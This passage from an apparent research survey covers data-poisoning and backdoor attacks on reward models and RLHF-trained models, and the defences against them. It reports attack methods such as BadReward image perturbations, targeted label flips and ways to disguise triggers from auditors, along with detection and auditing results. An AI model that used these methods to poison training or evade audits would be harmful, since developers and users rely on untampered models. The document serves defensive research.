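This division of labour fails if the attacker can get honest raters to choose the answer the attacker wants. Duan and colleagues built an attack of this kind, BadReward, for text-to-image models. In its more restricted version, the attacker submits a prompt with two images and has no control over the label. The attacker still needs the weights of the image encoder that the reward model builds on, but that encoder is often public.

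The attacker alters a good picture so that the encoder represents it much like a picture containing something else, such as strawberries. The change is too slight for most people to notice. The attacker then submits the altered picture alongside a worse one. Honest raters choose the altered picture because it is better, and the reward model learns to reward strawberries. With 2% of the preference data poisoned this way, the share of fruit pictures containing strawberries rose from 6–9% to 79–97%, depending on the image model and training method.

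Duan and colleagues also tested 120 of these pairs on three human raters. Individually, the raters preferred the altered image 78% to 89% of the time. Their combined verdict favoured it 92% of the time, so asking several people made the attack slightly more reliable. When asked to look for anomalies, they jointly flagged one of the 120 altered images.

The researchers then tried six statistical detectors. Some used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item is from the average, allowing for normal variation. Others used an isolation forest, which measures how quickly random splits separate an item from the rest. The last two used scores from a clean reward model. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

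| What the detector examined | AUROC | Poison caught, losing 1% of clean pairs | Poison caught, losing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image, Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image, isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between images, Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between images, isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward for the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
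| Reward gap between the images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Both isolation forests did worse than guessing. The 0.808 score may partly reflect that the poisoned images came from a different mix of image generators than the clean ones. Even if the result is real, it helps little. In a dataset of 44,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the best detector would remove 214 poisoned pairs along with 2,200 clean ones. The poisoned share would fall from 2% to 1.6%, and in one of Duan and colleagues' tests the reward model's bias was strongest when about 1.5% of the data was poisoned.

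BadReward may not carry over to chatbots, because text has no pixels that an attacker can adjust invisibly. But an attacker can still write poisoned text that looks ordinary. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters on 5,140 mathematics examples, 100 of them poisoned. The examples were for supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs, and the attacker wanted the model to reveal questions that other people had contributed. Each poisoned example asked for a question on some topic and gave a sensible question as the answer.

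The best filter flagged 39% of the poisoned examples, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which gives an F1 score of 0.378. Five of the ten filter settings caught no poisoned examples. A language model that judged each example's quality and safety had an F1 score of 0.024, about the same as random flagging, which is unsurprising because the poisoned examples had no quality or safety problems.

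The best filter would leave about 61 poisoned examples. In a separate test with 50 poisoned examples, Furukawa and Oprea could extract 8.8% of training questions nearly word for word, up from 2.4%. A developer who knew about this attack could search for answers that are themselves questions. The attack's success against general filters mostly shows how much filtering depends on the developer knowing what to look for.

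### Screening for labels that look wrong

False preference labels can also help reveal poisoning, since the label may contradict the content. Harmful content alone is not evidence of poisoning because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them. Dutta and colleagues give this warning to the language models they use as data auditors.

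A developer with some trusted labels could train a reward model on them and delete every new pair whose label differs from the model's prediction. If the model agreed with 73% of honest labels, as Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model did, and 5% of the new data were randomly chosen pairs with flipped labels, the filter would cut the poisoned share to 1.9%. That is below the level at which Rando and Tramèr's PPO backdoor appeared, but above the 1.5% that Sanderson and colleagues needed against DPO. The filter would also delete 27% of the honest labels, many of them close calls or minority opinions. If an attacker flipped only close calls, the filter would miss about half of them.

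In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a finer-grained method, a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to break another model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. From 16,384 features in a reward model, the researchers selected 32 related to safety, using GPT-4o to judge relevance. They then ranked about 102,000 preference pairs by how much more strongly the preferred answer activated the "safe" features than the rejected one did.

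Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing 4% at random gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. The gains are small and come from data with ordinary labelling noise. Shi and colleagues did not add poisoned pairs to test whether the method would find them.

The ranking can also guide an attack. Flipping the labels of the top-ranked 0.5% of pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.1, while flipping a random 0.5% did no damage. The targeted flips hardly changed the model's score for ordinary chat. SAFER might catch this attack, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of a pair's score and moves the pair from the top of the ranking to the bottom. An attacker who expected this check could flip pairs near the middle and accept a weaker effect.

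The method also requires the developer to choose a subject to inspect. Features about safety, for example, would probably not reveal labels that favour a brand. The developer also has to train an autoencoder and rate its features before screening can start.

### Separate sources, records and limits

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend keeping fine-tuning data separate from reward-model data, which is one defence that does not depend on recognising poisoned data. Their evidence is indirect, because they never trained a policy on the clean reward model's choices. Later PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues support the idea more directly.

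Separating the datasets costs little if the developer already buys data from several suppliers, but two datasets with different names may share contributors or copied examples. An attacker who knows about the separation can also contribute to both. It protects DPO much less, because poisoned preference pairs can install a backdoor by themselves. Using fresh prompts for PPO costs even less, and keeps a trigger in the preference data from reappearing during policy training.

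If a developer has recorded who supplied each prompt, answer and label, they can trace unwanted behaviour to an annotator after training. They train on half of the annotators' data, check whether the behaviour appears, and keep halving the group responsible. This finds a single culprit among 40 annotators in about six rounds, whereas leaving out one person at a time could take 40. The search depends on the developer already knowing which behaviour to test for and on one person having supplied enough poisoned data to cause it. Several accomplices who each supplied a little would be much harder to isolate, as would one person with several accounts.

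When the public supplies ratings, the developer can limit how much each account contributes, but the limit has to be lower than the number of ratings an attack needs. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would have let a single account supply all 100 poisoned examples in Hillel and colleagues' fake-news experiment. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 20 accounts. That limit would also discard most of what the most active honest users contribute, and an attacker can pay for more accounts, as with public leaderboards.

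### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

Trim-K, robust losses and reward-model hardening act during training. After that, the developer can only examine the finished model. The usual benchmarks miss a backdoor because their prompts don't contain the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because even if an auditor knew that the trigger was exactly five tokens long, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow more than $10^{22}$ combinations.

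Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of that of clean models trained on otherwise identical data. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 points, and the researchers suggest using it as a warning sign. However, a real auditor would not have a matching clean model, and without one could not easily tell the shift from the effects of training on clean data. These backdoors also came from supervised fine-tuning, so ones learned from preferences may leave different traces.

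### Searching for the trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find backdoors in five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models trained with RLHF, each with its own secret trigger. Contestants had to find a short string that, when added to any question, made a model's answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers.

The organisers received 12 valid entries. The winning team closed 91% of the gap between the score with no trigger and the score with the real triggers, and the runner-up closed 84%, but half of the entries closed less than 50%. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the real trigger and worked better, so an audit can uncover a real weakness without finding what the attacker planted.

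The conditions favoured the contestants. To make the backdoors strong, the organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr found necessary. Contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, what it did, where the trigger went and roughly how long it was, and they received hints about its form. Most importantly, the top two entries compared the models with one another. All five came from the same base model, so a token whose internal representation differed unusually between them probably belonged to a trigger. For four of the models, this reduced 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real auditor is unlikely to have such related models to compare.

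Hughes and colleagues tested auditing methods for someone who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that a backdoor exists. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never recovered the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 single tokens and ranking them by their effect worked better, placing the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

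That result depends on the researchers having put the planted trigger on the list and tried it in the right position. With about 150 test prompts per token, the search already requires 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair of tokens would require about 24,000 times as many. The ranking also meant little for some models because so many tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, including 97% of random tokens in one model. A developer would have good reason not to release such a model, but still wouldn't know whether anyone had tampered with it.

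An attacker can make a trigger harder to find by using a subject or a style. In one set of models, the backdoor made answers negative whenever a particular person came up, so there was no unusual token to find. But broad triggers can also respond to inputs they weren't meant for. A backdoor that researchers had tied to phrases for one American president also responded to the names of two others, which gives an auditor more chances to find it.

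### Auditing without a suspect behaviour

Two newer methods don't require guessing the trigger or its effect. One is a scanner from Microsoft that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for triggers in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner is also less suited to triggers that vary. Its reliance on memorised examples may be a particular problem under PPO, because the policy learns from its own answers and may never memorise an annotator's prompts.

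*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the other method. The auditor trains a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and examines those where they still differ most. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning tend to stand out too, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger.

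The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. On two of the models from the 2024 competition, the method scored 0.69 and 0.80, compared with 0.02 for a random order. On a model that switches to hostile output after a fixed string, it scored 0.34. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included prompts related to the backdoors, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had fewer such prompts would find less. Someone must also read the top-ranked prompts to work out what is wrong, and the method assumes that the trusted model is clean.

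Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the trusted model's on prompts near the trigger. They report that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise, matching activity on clean prompts. Backdoors that remove refusals mostly failed to install, and their success rate fell from 39% to 9%. Backdoors that make the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the extra training had ruined. Nobody has reported running the newer detector on these disguised models. The disguise requires control of the training process, which an annotator doesn't have.

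### Repairing or filtering the model

Backdoors can be hard to remove even after they are found. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning off a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues deleted parts of their models instead. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by a quarter. Removing 90% of a model strengthened backdoors that made its tone negative. If the developer has clean data and good records, retraining without the suspect labels is more dependable, though it is usually the most expensive repair.

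A filter on the deployed model's output can block some harm without retraining. Duan and colleagues tried one on a BadReward backdoor that added blood to pictures of traffic accidents. The filter cut the share of requests that produced a visible bloody image from 62% to 4%, but it rejected 75% of all the pictures, including 43 of the 97 without blood. Neither of the two filters they tested changed the result by more than three percentage points against the other five backdoors, which added things like strawberries or eyeglasses. The filters screened for unsafe images, and these additions were harmless.
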